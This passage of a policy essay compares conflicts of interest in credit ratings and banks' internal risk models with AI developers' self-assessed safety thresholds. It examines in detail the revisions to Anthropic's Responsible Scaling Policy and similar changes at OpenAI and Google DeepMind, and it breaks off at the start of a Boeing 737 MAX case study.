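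The ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one calculation, speculative-grade firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years where Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

Firms' accounts predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch did best, which suggests that firms there had not become harder to assess. This matters because Fitch did not enter industries at random and might have done best where defaults were hard to foresee.

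Competition can loosen ratings through "rating shopping", in which an issuer approaches several agencies and publishes only the ratings it likes. This is difficult with ordinary American corporate bonds, because Moody's and S&P rate practically all of them whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the more likely explanation. A strict agency loses some business today but earns trust that brings in business later. A third agency reduces that later income, so the strict agency has less reason to protect its reputation.

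Reputation is weak protection when mistakes take years to show, and agencies first rate many corporate bonds ten or even twenty years before the final repayment. Stock analysts, by contrast, make short-term predictions, and the investors who use their advice pay them indirectly. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that competition improves analysts' work, and a study finding that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when a second agency entered the market. So competition alone does not explain the loosening. It seems to do most harm when the rated party pays and nobody finds out for years whether the rating was right.

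### How pools of mortgages became AAA

A single mortgage to a borrower with a poor credit record would never earn an AAA rating. But a bank could pool thousands of such mortgages and sell claims on the pool in slices, called tranches. The lowest slice took the first losses, then the next one up. If the lower slices could absorb losses of 20% of the pool's value, investors in the top slice lost nothing until losses exceeded that level. Banks then bought slices from many such pools, put them into a new pool and sliced that as well. These second pools were one type of collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. Other types contained corporate loans or bonds.

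AAA slices were easier to sell, so a bank assembling a CDO wanted the AAA slice to be as large as possible. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes the rating process. The bank's staff had free use of the agency's software and could often tell what rating a design would get before they asked for one. The two sides might then discuss the assumptions and go through several versions. If they still disagreed, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and use another agency's rating. Banks could shop for ratings this way because an agency could not rate a CDO from public information alone, as it could a corporate bond.

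Griffin and Tang obtained one leading agency's data on 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency rated AAA with the share that its own model would have rated AAA. The actual share was larger in 84% of cases, and the average addition was 12.1% of the CDO. The agency added most to the CDOs with the smallest AAA shares under its model. In the fifth with the smallest model shares, the average AAA share rose from 42.6% to 69.4%, while in the fifth with the largest, the agency added almost nothing.

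Griffin and Tang checked good reasons an agency might have to depart from its model, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses, and found that they did not explain the additions. CDOs with larger additions also had worse downgrades later, a result they kept in the published article (Griffin and Tang 2012).

The agency had a written limit on the default probability of AAA slices but did not keep to it. Of the AAA-rated CDOs issued up to March 2007, only 1.4% met that limit, and more than nine in ten met only the looser limit for AA. From around 1 April 2007, most new CDOs complied exactly. The 2009 draft estimates that if the agency had followed both its model and its limits, the slices it rated AAA would have averaged BBB, near the bottom of investment grade. It puts the total difference in value across the 916 CDOs at about $86 billion.

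Large losses on CDOs began in mid-2007. Securities backed by home loans accounted for 64% of all downgrades of such products in 2007 and 2008, according to *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010). By October 2008, CDOs built from slices of other pools had cost Citigroup $34.1 billion, the insurer AIG $33.2 billion and the investment bank Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion.

### Could it have been an honest mistake?

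The agencies said that almost nobody had foreseen the collapse. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that the Securities and Exchange Commission had found no evidence that S&P compromised its standards to please issuers. The commission had examined more than two million emails, and Griffin and Tang think the evidence of mishandling was mainly a few embarrassing emails. In the best-known email, an analyst worried that the agency's model missed half of a deal's risk.

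A small example shows how much damage an innocent mistake could do. Suppose a pool contains two loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the safe slice fails only if both default. The chance of that depends on how strongly the two defaults are correlated. If *p* is each loan's chance of default and *r* is the correlation, the slice fails with probability

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

| Correlation between the defaults | Chance that the safe slice fails |
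|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (they always coincide) | 10% |

Each loan is equally risky in every row, so an analyst could estimate the risk of every mortgage perfectly and still be wrong about the slice by a factor of ten. The correlation is also hard to estimate while house prices are rising everywhere, because few people default then and it isn't clear how many would default together in a slump. Errors in the default rate and the correlation also compound. If the true chance of default is 15% and the correlation is 0.2, the slice fails 4.8% of the time, but an analyst who assumed a 10% chance and independent defaults would have expected 1%.

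Model error of this kind was probably a large part of what went wrong, and it can happen without a bad motive. But it can't easily explain the additions that Griffin and Tang found, because the agency made them after running the model. Random misjudgements would also have shrunk the AAA slice about as often as they enlarged it.

Honest error and commercial pressure can also reinforce each other. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a study of CDOs rated before the crisis, found that S&P and Moody's often disagreed about how closely defaults would move together, and even about the quality of the underlying assets. An agency tended to give higher ratings than its own model supported when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. One agency's honest optimism could therefore lead the other to inflate its ratings, even when the other's own model was more accurate.

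*Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), from the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the issuer-pays model. It points out that lower-rated securities defaulted more often over ten years, even among mortgage securities and CDOs, and concludes that issuer-pays gives a stronger and less biased signal than a system run by investors or governments.

The agencies may well have ranked the slices in the right order. But if every slice that deserved BBB got AAA, and every slice that deserved B got BBB, the order would still be right, and a rule that let cautious investors buy only AAA would have failed. Becker and Milbourn make a similar point, that regulations and contracts need each category to keep the same meaning over time. So does a capability threshold, because knowing that one model is more dangerous than another doesn't show whether either has crossed it.

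### Banks that rate their own loans

Banks fund some of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Owners generally prefer to put in less, so regulators set a minimum. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from 27 jurisdictions, writes the international standards.

The Basel Committee's first agreement, in 1988, sorted loans into a few groups with fixed risk weights. A loan to a company had a weight of 100%, however risky the company was. With a capital requirement of 8%, a bank had to hold €8 of capital against a €100 loan to any company. Banks therefore had a reason to choose riskier borrowers, who paid more interest and required no extra capital.

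The second agreement, Basel II, took effect in Germany in 2007 and let banks use their own models to estimate the chance that a borrower will default within a year. A formula turns this estimate and some other figures into a risk weight. If the weight is 50%, the bank needs only €4 of capital for the same loan. A bank can therefore reduce the capital it needs by lending more carefully, but also by underestimating the chance of default.

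*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) measured the effect with loan records from Germany's central bank. Of 1,603 banks, 45 applied to use their own models. The supervisor had to approve each model, so these banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time over several years. During the move, they estimated default risk for loans under both systems, but the estimates affected their capital requirement only for loans under the new one.

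That made a good comparison possible, because one company might have loans from two banks, one where the estimate counted and one where it didn't yet. Both banks were estimating the company's chance of defaulting in the next year. The estimate was 22% to 29% lower where it counted, enough to cut the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The low estimates were also wrong. If the banks had used the default rates that actually occurred, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the loans under the new system, 76% more than they had to hold. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than their models showed.

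The supervisor required a bank to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years. The bank also had to check approved models every year and adjust them if their estimates did not match actual losses. Banks had to start with the models that worked well, so the loans that moved first should have had the best estimates, but those estimates were still biased.

Behn and colleagues found that the gap came mostly from loans that banks made after the reform. Estimates for existing loans did not suddenly drop when those loans moved to the new system, and the researchers do not accuse the banks of fraud. Their conclusion resembles Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for hitting it. This can happen without anyone falsifying a figure, since staff may pursue borrowers whose risk the model underestimates, or leave their private doubts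 about a borrower out of the model.

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) found a similar bias in the United States by looking at large loans that several banks had made jointly. The data covered risk estimates from 15 banks between 2010 and 2013, including some banks that were still preparing to use their models for capital rules. For the same borrowers at the same time, one bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's averaged 69% above it.

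Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates of default risk. For each percentage point less capital a bank had relative to its risk-weighted loans, its estimate of a borrower's chance of default was 0.07 percentage points lower on average. Across whole portfolios, the gap between weakly and strongly capitalised banks could reach one percentage point. For a typical loan, reducing the estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers the risk weight from 90% to 75%, so the bank needs about a sixth less capital for it.

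This comparison shows that the banks' estimates differed in a way that suited those who made them, but not which bank was right. The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which suggests that it wasn't just because banks with little capital are less cautious by nature. The weaker banks' estimates were also less closely related to the interest they charged, so these banks seem to have left out of their reports some things they considered when setting interest rates.

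A third study, *Strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2016), looked at banks' trading holdings rather than their loans. Banks under-reported the risk of these holdings more when their capital had fallen, and most when the whole financial system was under strain, which is when supervisors most needed accurate information.

The bias was smaller where somebody could check the banks' estimates. Plosser and Santos found less bias for publicly traded borrowers, which publish more information and usually have an outside rating. Behn and colleagues also found less bias for the few German companies with outside ratings, and more where the rules let banks estimate more of the figures in the formula. In both countries, the banks' room for judgement mattered as well as their motive for using it.

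### A floor under the models

In 2017 the Basel Committee let banks keep using their own models but agreed an output floor, which limits how much a bank can gain from them. A bank calculates its capital requirement with its own models and again by the standard method, and it must hold at least 72.5% of the standard figure.

| Standard method | Bank's own model | Capital the bank must hold |
|---|---|---|
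| €100 million | €90 million | €90 million |
| €100 million | €80 million | €80 million |
| €100 million | €60 million | €72.5 million |

The floor stops only the largest reductions in capital requirements, so it does nothing about a bank whose model gives a requirement of €80 million when an honest model would give €90 million. It also raises the requirement for a bank whose loans really are safe enough to justify a lower one. But the supervisor doesn't have to prove that a model is biased, which Behn and colleagues consider very hard for a bank with more than a hundred models. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reports that the floor would have raised requirements for 6% of banks at the end of 2021, and that the Basel Committee expected this share to reach almost a quarter by 2028.

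The floor was due to start in January 2022, but the committee postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. The committee has no legal power over its member jurisdictions. In October 2025 the Basel Committee (2025) reported that the floor was in force in about 80% of them, with the United States and the United Kingdom among the exceptions.

The UK delayed the start of its Basel III rules to January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do, according to JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026*. The UK published its final rules in January 2026, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026), which warns of growing differences between jurisdictions. In May, Bautzer and Wilkes's *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026) reported that the American proposal had no deadline. On 1 December the Federal Reserve was still preparing its final rules,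 according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

The European Union adopted the floor with temporary relief for its banks and was already considering changes. Walker reported in *Rewriting the output floor* (November 2026) that making the relief permanent would reduce requirements more than the other options by 2033. Governments may loosen a rule meant to correct loose ratings, at least when each worries that its own banks will face stricter rules than foreign competitors.

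### Which of these conditions apply to AI developers?

The studies suggest that four conditions make lenient ratings more likely and that some arrangements limit leniency. Most of the four conditions apply to AI developers, and the limiting arrangements are weaker or missing in their case.

| | In finance | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier gains from leniency | Agencies earn fees, and banks need less capital | Yes. It can avoid safeguards and delays |
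| Competition | Agencies compete for issuers | Yes, but to sell models, not ratings |
| Room for judgement | Additions to the model's answer, and estimates for private companies | Yes, and the developer also writes the definition |
| Late feedback | Bonds may take 10 or 20 years to mature | Very late for rare catastrophes, sooner for cyberattacks |
| Others rate the same thing | Unsolicited ratings, and several banks in one loan | Outsiders test some models, but nobody else assigns a class under the policy |
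| A limit on the classifier's discretion | The output floor, where governments have adopted it | No equivalent in the developer's own thresholds |

An issuer could take its CDO to a more lenient agency, but a developer has no need to shop around because it rates its own models. Competition still matters to a developer because a competitor might release a similar model first. The closest parallel is an agency that gave a CDO a higher rating than its own rating model implied when its rival was more lenient. A developer could similarly read its threshold more loosely after a competitor released a comparable model without strong safeguards.

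A developer can also rewrite its own threshold, whereas German banks could influence the estimate that went into the formula but not the formula itself.

The most serious difference between banks and AI developers may be how easily their mistakes can be detected. A bank that underestimates the risk of a thousand loans will eventually see too many defaults, and an economist can measure the error. A developer classifies only a handful of models a year. If it wrongly places one below a threshold for biological weapons, most likely nothing will happen, because very few people attempt such attacks, and the absence of an attack will seem to confirm the classification. Cyberattacks are common enough that mistakes in classifying cyber capabilities will show within months.

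The biases in these studies were also moderate. S&P's ratings rose by a fifth of a category, and German banks' estimates fell by about a quarter, which adds up to billions of euros over many thousands of loans. A bias of the same size at an AI company would misclassify only models close to a threshold, and each error would look like a reasonable judgement, though it could matter far more than a misclassified loan.

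Some reasons for restraint are stronger in AI than in credit rating. A few well-known companies make the leading models, so a scandal would be hard to recover from, and their employees and their employees' families would be exposed to a catastrophe like everyone else. But the rating agencies' executives also said that reputation mattered more to them than revenue, and Becker and Milbourn found that this motive weakened as competition grew.

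The bank studies suggest that a developer's judgements deserve the closest attention when it is short of money or falling behind its competitors, because banks understated risk most when they were short of capital. In Germany, the old estimates stayed the same and the bias came from new loans, so a company's past determinations may reveal little loosening, and its choice of tests for the next model may reveal more.

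Researchers could also copy Plosser and Santos's method. Several developers and outside testers would each classify the same model from the same evidence, without seeing one another's answers. If the model's own developer regularly gave it a lower class than the others did, the difference would measure the developer's bias without anyone having to wait for a disaster.

An output floor would be harder to copy for AI. It would need a standard method for every company, such as minimum safeguards for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whatever the developer's own tests showed. Such a rule would misjudge some models, just as a fixed weight of 100% misjudged many loans. Banks had a standard calculation that regulators had used since 1988, but AI has none with a comparable record.

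## Have AI companies loosened their own thresholds?

AI developers can rewrite their own thresholds. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023 and keeps a public changelog that gives reasons for most of the changes, so anyone can check whether each change loosened or tightened the policy and what the company was about to do at the time.

### Eighteen changes at Anthropic

The table below draws on the changelog in Anthropic's current policy and on the wording of successive versions. A change counts as looser if, for the same model and the same evidence, the new text requires less of Anthropic or allows something the old text prohibited. It counts as stricter if the reverse is true, and as unclear if it does some of both. Changes are classified the same way however good the reason for them, so dropping a pointless rule still counts as looser.

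| Version, and what was pending | Before | After | Stated reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 15 October 2024. Updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet a week later | Tests every three months | Tests every six months | Three months led to rushed tests | Looser |
| 2.0 | Tests specified in advance show whether a model is too close to a threshold | Anthropic must show that the model is far enough below it | Fixed tests can miss dangers or be too cautious | Unclear |
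| 2.0 | Early signs that a model could copy itself and survive unaided trigger ASL-3 | They trigger more testing | ASL-3 is unnecessary at that level | Looser |
| 2.0 | No threshold for automated research | Threshold added | Progress could outpace risk assessment | Stricter |
| 2.0 | A reckless rival can justify looser rules in an "extreme emergency" | Safeguards may drop if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic would then add little risk | Looser |
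| 2.1, 31 March 2025. Claude Opus 4 seven weeks later | Define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below | Review all thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level | Avoids needless complexity | Looser |
| 2.1 | No threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Threshold added | Clarifies what would need more than ASL-3 | Stricter |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025. Claude Opus 4 eight days later | ASL-3 security covers most risk from employees | It covers only "basic" risk from employees | Few employees could steal a model, and jailbreaks are likelier | Looser |
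| 3.0, 24 February 2026. Mythos Preview in April | Pause if safeguards are not ready | No general promise to pause | A lone pause could put careless companies in front | Looser |
| 3.0 | Named safeguards for more dangerous future models | A "strong argument" that risk is low, recommended to the whole industry | Lists of controls are too rigid | Looser |
| 3.0 | Covers nuclear and radiological weapons, with no separate category for sabotage by models | Drops those weapons and adds sabotage | None for dropping them | Unclear |
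| 3.0 | Reports on individual models | Also regular reports on overall risk, and public safety goals | More openness about risk | Stricter |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026. Mythos Preview the same month | Automated research compared with progress in 2018–2024 | Compared with estimated progress without AI's help | Clearer definition | Unclear |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026. Fable 5 in June | Anthropic consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust on policy changes | The trust can also demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None | Stricter |
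| 3.3, 26 May 2026. Fable 5 two weeks later | Novel weapons: significant help to expert-backed teams | Novel weapons: replacing a world-leading specialist | Closer fit to the threat | Unclear |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026. Cut-off date for the August Risk Report a week later | Progress must double compared with one baseline | It must double compared with two | Aims to catch runaway self-improvement | Looser |
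| 3.4 | All staff with regular clearance see the full Risk Report | At least 200 employees see it | Protects sensitive information as the company grows | Looser |
| 3.4 | No duty to disclose redactions | Anthropic must disclose them | None, but it already did so | Stricter |

Anthropic loosened its rules nine times and tightened them five times. If each of those 14 changes had been equally likely to loosen or tighten the rules, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of nine or more loosening them. The count alone is therefore weak evidence of a trend, and someone else might divide the changes differently, so what each change did matters more than the count.

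### A late test and an exception for insiders

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods). In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late. When it published version 2.0, Anthropic admitted this, said the delay had allowed for better tests, and extended the interval to six months.

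Anthropic admitted three other lapses at the same time, one of which concerned a safety buffer. Its 2023 policy called for tests that would give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to do this, because nobody could predict such distances with confidence. Version 2.0 of the policy replaced the sixfold figure with a general requirement.

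In both cases Anthropic relaxed a rule it had failed to keep. That may have been sensible, since a three-day delay did no obvious harm and a buffer nobody can measure offers no protection. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance. One reader commenting on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worried about leaving more to a chief executive who is "hugely incentivized" to release models. Another replied that the old policy hadn't fully specified its tests either.

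The change in version 2.2 is harder to defend because Anthropic no longer promises to protect a model's weights from the employees best placed to steal them. The previous version covered theft by most employees and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defines as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

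Anthropic argued that the danger from known weapons comes from many people getting unrestricted use of a model, and that a jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause this. But a thief could also post the weights online for anyone to use. Anthropic could have made the same argument at any time since 2023, but made it eight days before releasing the first model that needed this level of security. It has not published enough to show whether it would have met the old standard on the release date, so it is unclear whether it needed the exception.

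### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy said in bold type that the company would pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's response to the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

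By version 2.2, the policy spelled out what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready. It would first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from customers, or delete the weights if it couldn't secure them. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place. Anthropic expected temporary measures would nearly always be enough.

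Version 3.0 removed all this. Anthropic now promises to delay development only when it has a clear lead or when all its close competitors are being careful too. It argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses while others continue with weak protections, it says, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models.

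The argument requires more than the claim that pausing alone achieves little. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the chance of a catastrophe depends on what Anthropic and its competitors do.

| | Competitors are careful | Competitors are careless |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pauses when its safeguards aren't ready | 1% | 11% |
| Anthropic carries on | 4% | 10% |

Pausing makes the world safer if the competitors are careful and slightly more dangerous if they aren't. If the 11% were 9%, Anthropic should pause whatever the others do. Nobody can measure the difference between 9% and 11%, and a company that wants to keep selling models has an interest in believing the higher figure, though that interest doesn't make the figure wrong.

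Anthropic had rejected a similar argument in 2023. It wrote in a footnote to its original policy that other companies' models should not count towards the baseline, since it was not acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose a catastrophic risk "just because other language models" did. The policy did allow a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

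Version 2.0 widened this exception to cover any competitor that passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, provided that it acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. GovAI points out that every commitment was therefore conditional in principle, even before 2026. Version 3.0 replaced the strong default safeguards with weaker ones, which Anthropic will raise if its competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead.

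Anthropic also wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, stopping while less careful companies pushed ahead, had "not yet arisen". So it removed the promise before the problem had occurred, even though the old policy already had an exception for it.

### A narrower threshold for new weapons?

Until May 2026, a model crossed the threshold for novel weapons if it could significantly help attackers, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, to make and use a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Under version 3.3, the model must be able to stand in for a scarce, world-leading specialist at every stage from design to dissemination, but the weapon only has to be about as destructive as COVID-19.

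Suppose a model guides a team of capable biologists through most of the work on a virus far worse than COVID-19, but they still need a leading specialist for the last stage. That model would probably have crossed the old threshold, but it falls short of the new one. A model that could replace the specialist entirely, but only for a virus about as bad as COVID-19, would cross the new threshold but not the old one.

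According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic described this revision as a clarification in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. But the revision changed the substance of the threshold, because the same model could meet it under one wording and not the other. Mowshowitz thinks it is reasonable to focus mainly on the scenario in which scarce expertise stops being a barrier, but he worries about considering only that scenario. Anthropic released Fable 5 two weeks after the revision, and whether the change mattered depends on how Fable 5 would have been judged under the old wording.

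Version 3.2 is easier to classify because it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers that could embarrass the company, including the right to demand an outside review. The trust had not used that right by the time of the August Risk Report, although METR reviewed part of that report anyway.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 revision loosened its framework by dropping the persuasion category and the fixed scores for protected models, but tightened it by making the Critical level in cybersecurity easier to reach. OpenAI published the revision a day before it released its o3 model.

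The same revision added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its safeguards, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. This last condition stops two companies from taking turns undercutting each other, which Anthropic's 2024 clause did not do, but it may require little of OpenAI if the competitor has almost no safeguards.

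Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic used much the same reasoning a year later when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

Google DeepMind's more recent revisions have been stricter. It added new thresholds and, in April 2026, extended its security standard to cover insiders, less than a year after Anthropic had excluded many insiders from its own. These changes suggest that competition does not force every developer to loosen its rules, although Google DeepMind may have been catching up, since SaferAI had scored its framework well below Anthropic's in 2025.

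### Pressure, learning or a collective problem

Commercial pressure, learning and a collective action problem could each explain why companies change their rules, and they predict somewhat different records.

| Explanation | When changes should come | Which way they should go |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Just before a rule would become expensive | Mostly looser |
| Learning | After a new finding, or after a rule has worked badly in practice | Either way |
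| Collective action problem | After competitors or governments have failed to follow | Looser where a rule is costly and helps only if others adopt it |

At least three of Anthropic's eight policy revisions took effect in the two weeks before a model release, but that is little evidence of a pattern. A company that releases a model every two months spends about a quarter of its time within two weeks of the next release, so about two of the eight revisions would be expected to fall in that window by chance.

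Anthropic's later changes to its stricter rules are better evidence of pressure. Three of the five rules concern reporting and oversight. The other two are new thresholds that Anthropic added when its models were still well below them, one for automated research in 2024 and one for help to state weapons programmes in 2025. In February 2026, when its models were much closer to the thresholds, Anthropic removed the lower of its two automated-research thresholds and stopped promising security against state attackers at the higher one. For advanced weapons, it had expected to require a new level of safeguards, ASL-4. It now promises safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses.

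A company can easily promise safeguards for a distant model. Anthropic weakened its promises when the models arrived and it had to put the safeguards in place. Learning could also explain this timing, since people find out what a safeguard involves when they try to build it. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, stresses how much effort the ASL-3 protections took, according to GovAI, and says that the very highest standard of security isn't currently possible.

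Learning explains the changes to testing in version 2.0 well, since Anthropic had tried the rules for a year and found specific faults, but it explains the other changes less well. Apart from the insider exception and the new weapons threshold, later changes to Anthropic's obligations seldom rest on a new assessment of how an attack would happen, and the changelog cites no experiment showing that a danger was smaller than the company had thought. Anthropic's reason is usually that a rule was rigid, complicated or hard to put into practice.

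The collective action explanation fits version 3.0, in which Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and gave up the demanding promises whose value depends most on what other developers do. But this reasoning can't explain the insider exception, which Anthropic justified without mentioning competitors. It also implies that Anthropic should want binding rules for everyone, as GovAI says, and should push harder for them. By October 2026 the company had drafted a bill. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than the rival Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. He didn't think it was clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

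Commercial pressure and the collective action problem are also hard to separate, because both come from competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" (Amodei, 2026). A company in such a race can sincerely believe that stopping would do no good and also know that it would lose it a lot of money.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

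Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic did. He accepts that the policy always allowed revisions, and thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change instead of quietly ignoring its promise later. But he objects that people relied on the promise and that Anthropic benefited from that reliance.

He has good evidence of this. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the sentence in bold type. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Some people relied partly on such assurances when deciding whether to support Anthropic or work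 there.

Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants the company held to account for having made the promise. Mowshowitz largely agrees. He also expects the change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and to make the next promise from any of them less believable.

Anthropic's defenders describe the original promise as weaker. Karnofsky calls it an "implied" commitment, and the 2023 wording gives him some support. Anthropic wrote in the policy that following the safety levels "implies that we commit to pause", and in the accompanying announcement that the system "implicitly requires" a pause. But Anthropic also called this commitment the most notable part of its policy, so it was reasonable for readers to treat it as a commitment.

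Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his defence of the rewrite, he says one original aim was to create "forcing functions". If a company may not train a more capable model until certain protections exist, its staff have an urgent reason to build them. According to Anthropic, this worked for ASL-3.

The rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because admitting it could trigger ruinously expensive safeguards or a pause. A policy that lets the company say "this model is risky and we are going ahead" may produce more honest reports, which is an advantage if people outside the company can act on them.

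GovAI's researchers disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and then use its exception for when competitors were careless, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because, under the exception, the company would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections and promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and no more expensive.

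They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. There is little sign of this so far. Google DeepMind's next revision, two months later, was stricter, and OpenAI had not published a new version of its framework by early December.

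Anthropic followed its own procedure for amending the policy, so it didn't technically violate the policy. But it abandoned a promise that its employees had presented as binding, and the exception GovAI mentions was in a footnote that Anthropic did little to publicize. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, has said the company misjudged how policy and coordination would develop. That may be true, but the promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold even in difficult circumstances.

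### What Anthropic held back

Besides the written rules, the record includes what companies say they have done. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's "race to the top" in a reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that had also disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework. The "race to the top" is the idea that a careful company can succeed commercially and make its competitors compete on safety. Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and had turned away companies under Chinese control.

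Both decisions cost the company sales. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April but did not offer the public a model of that class until it released Fable 5 on 9 June. That gap is about two months, so Amodei was presumably counting from when the company first had the model. Even then, Anthropic restricted Fable 5 enough to annoy its customers. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company had been quietly downgrading some requests over national security concerns and had agreed to tell users when it did so.

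Anthropic's conduct did not become less careful while its promises weakened, as it should have if commercial pressure had simply worn down the company's caution. Anthropic held back its most valuable product within weeks of dropping the promise to pause. It later kept the stronger Model 2 for internal use, and in September it gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

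The Mythos decision is also in some tension with the argument for version 3.0. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had broadly similar hacking abilities. Anthropic kept withholding Mythos from the public, so it evidently believed that one company's restraint could still do some good, perhaps by giving defenders time to repair their software. But a company gives up much less by delaying a release for a few months than by starting an open-ended pause, so Anthropic could consistently think the delay worthwhile and a pause pointless.

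None of this restraint came from a threshold, since Anthropic's policy still had none for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz expects this to continue. He thinks Anthropic or another leading company will rewrite or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and will treat an obviously dangerous model as though it had crossed a threshold even if it hasn't.

He still wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, and to require much stronger reasons for changing a rule while a model is waiting. He has also said he will publicly admit he was wrong about version 3.0 if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period in a way that seriously hurts the company. The Mythos delay probably doesn't qualify, because Anthropic held back a release but kept developing stronger models.

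## Can outside reviewers and laws take over the classifying?

An American aircraft maker needs the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify that a new airliner's design is safe before an airline can carry passengers in it. But the FAA lets some of the manufacturer's employees check the design on the agency's behalf, and it relied heavily on Boeing's staff when it certified the 737 MAX in 2017. Two of these planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

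### How Boeing classed a software failure

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s that tended to push the nose up when the plane was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose back down. If the sensor that measured the angle gave a false high reading, MCAS would push down the nose of a plane that was flying normally. It did so more than 20 times in six minutes on the Indonesian flight.

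Boeing sorted possible failures into four classes: minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. It classed an unwanted activation of MCAS at full strength as "major", according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. That meant Boeing expected the failure to be rare and, at worst, to make the plane harder to control, remove a backup or give the crew more work.

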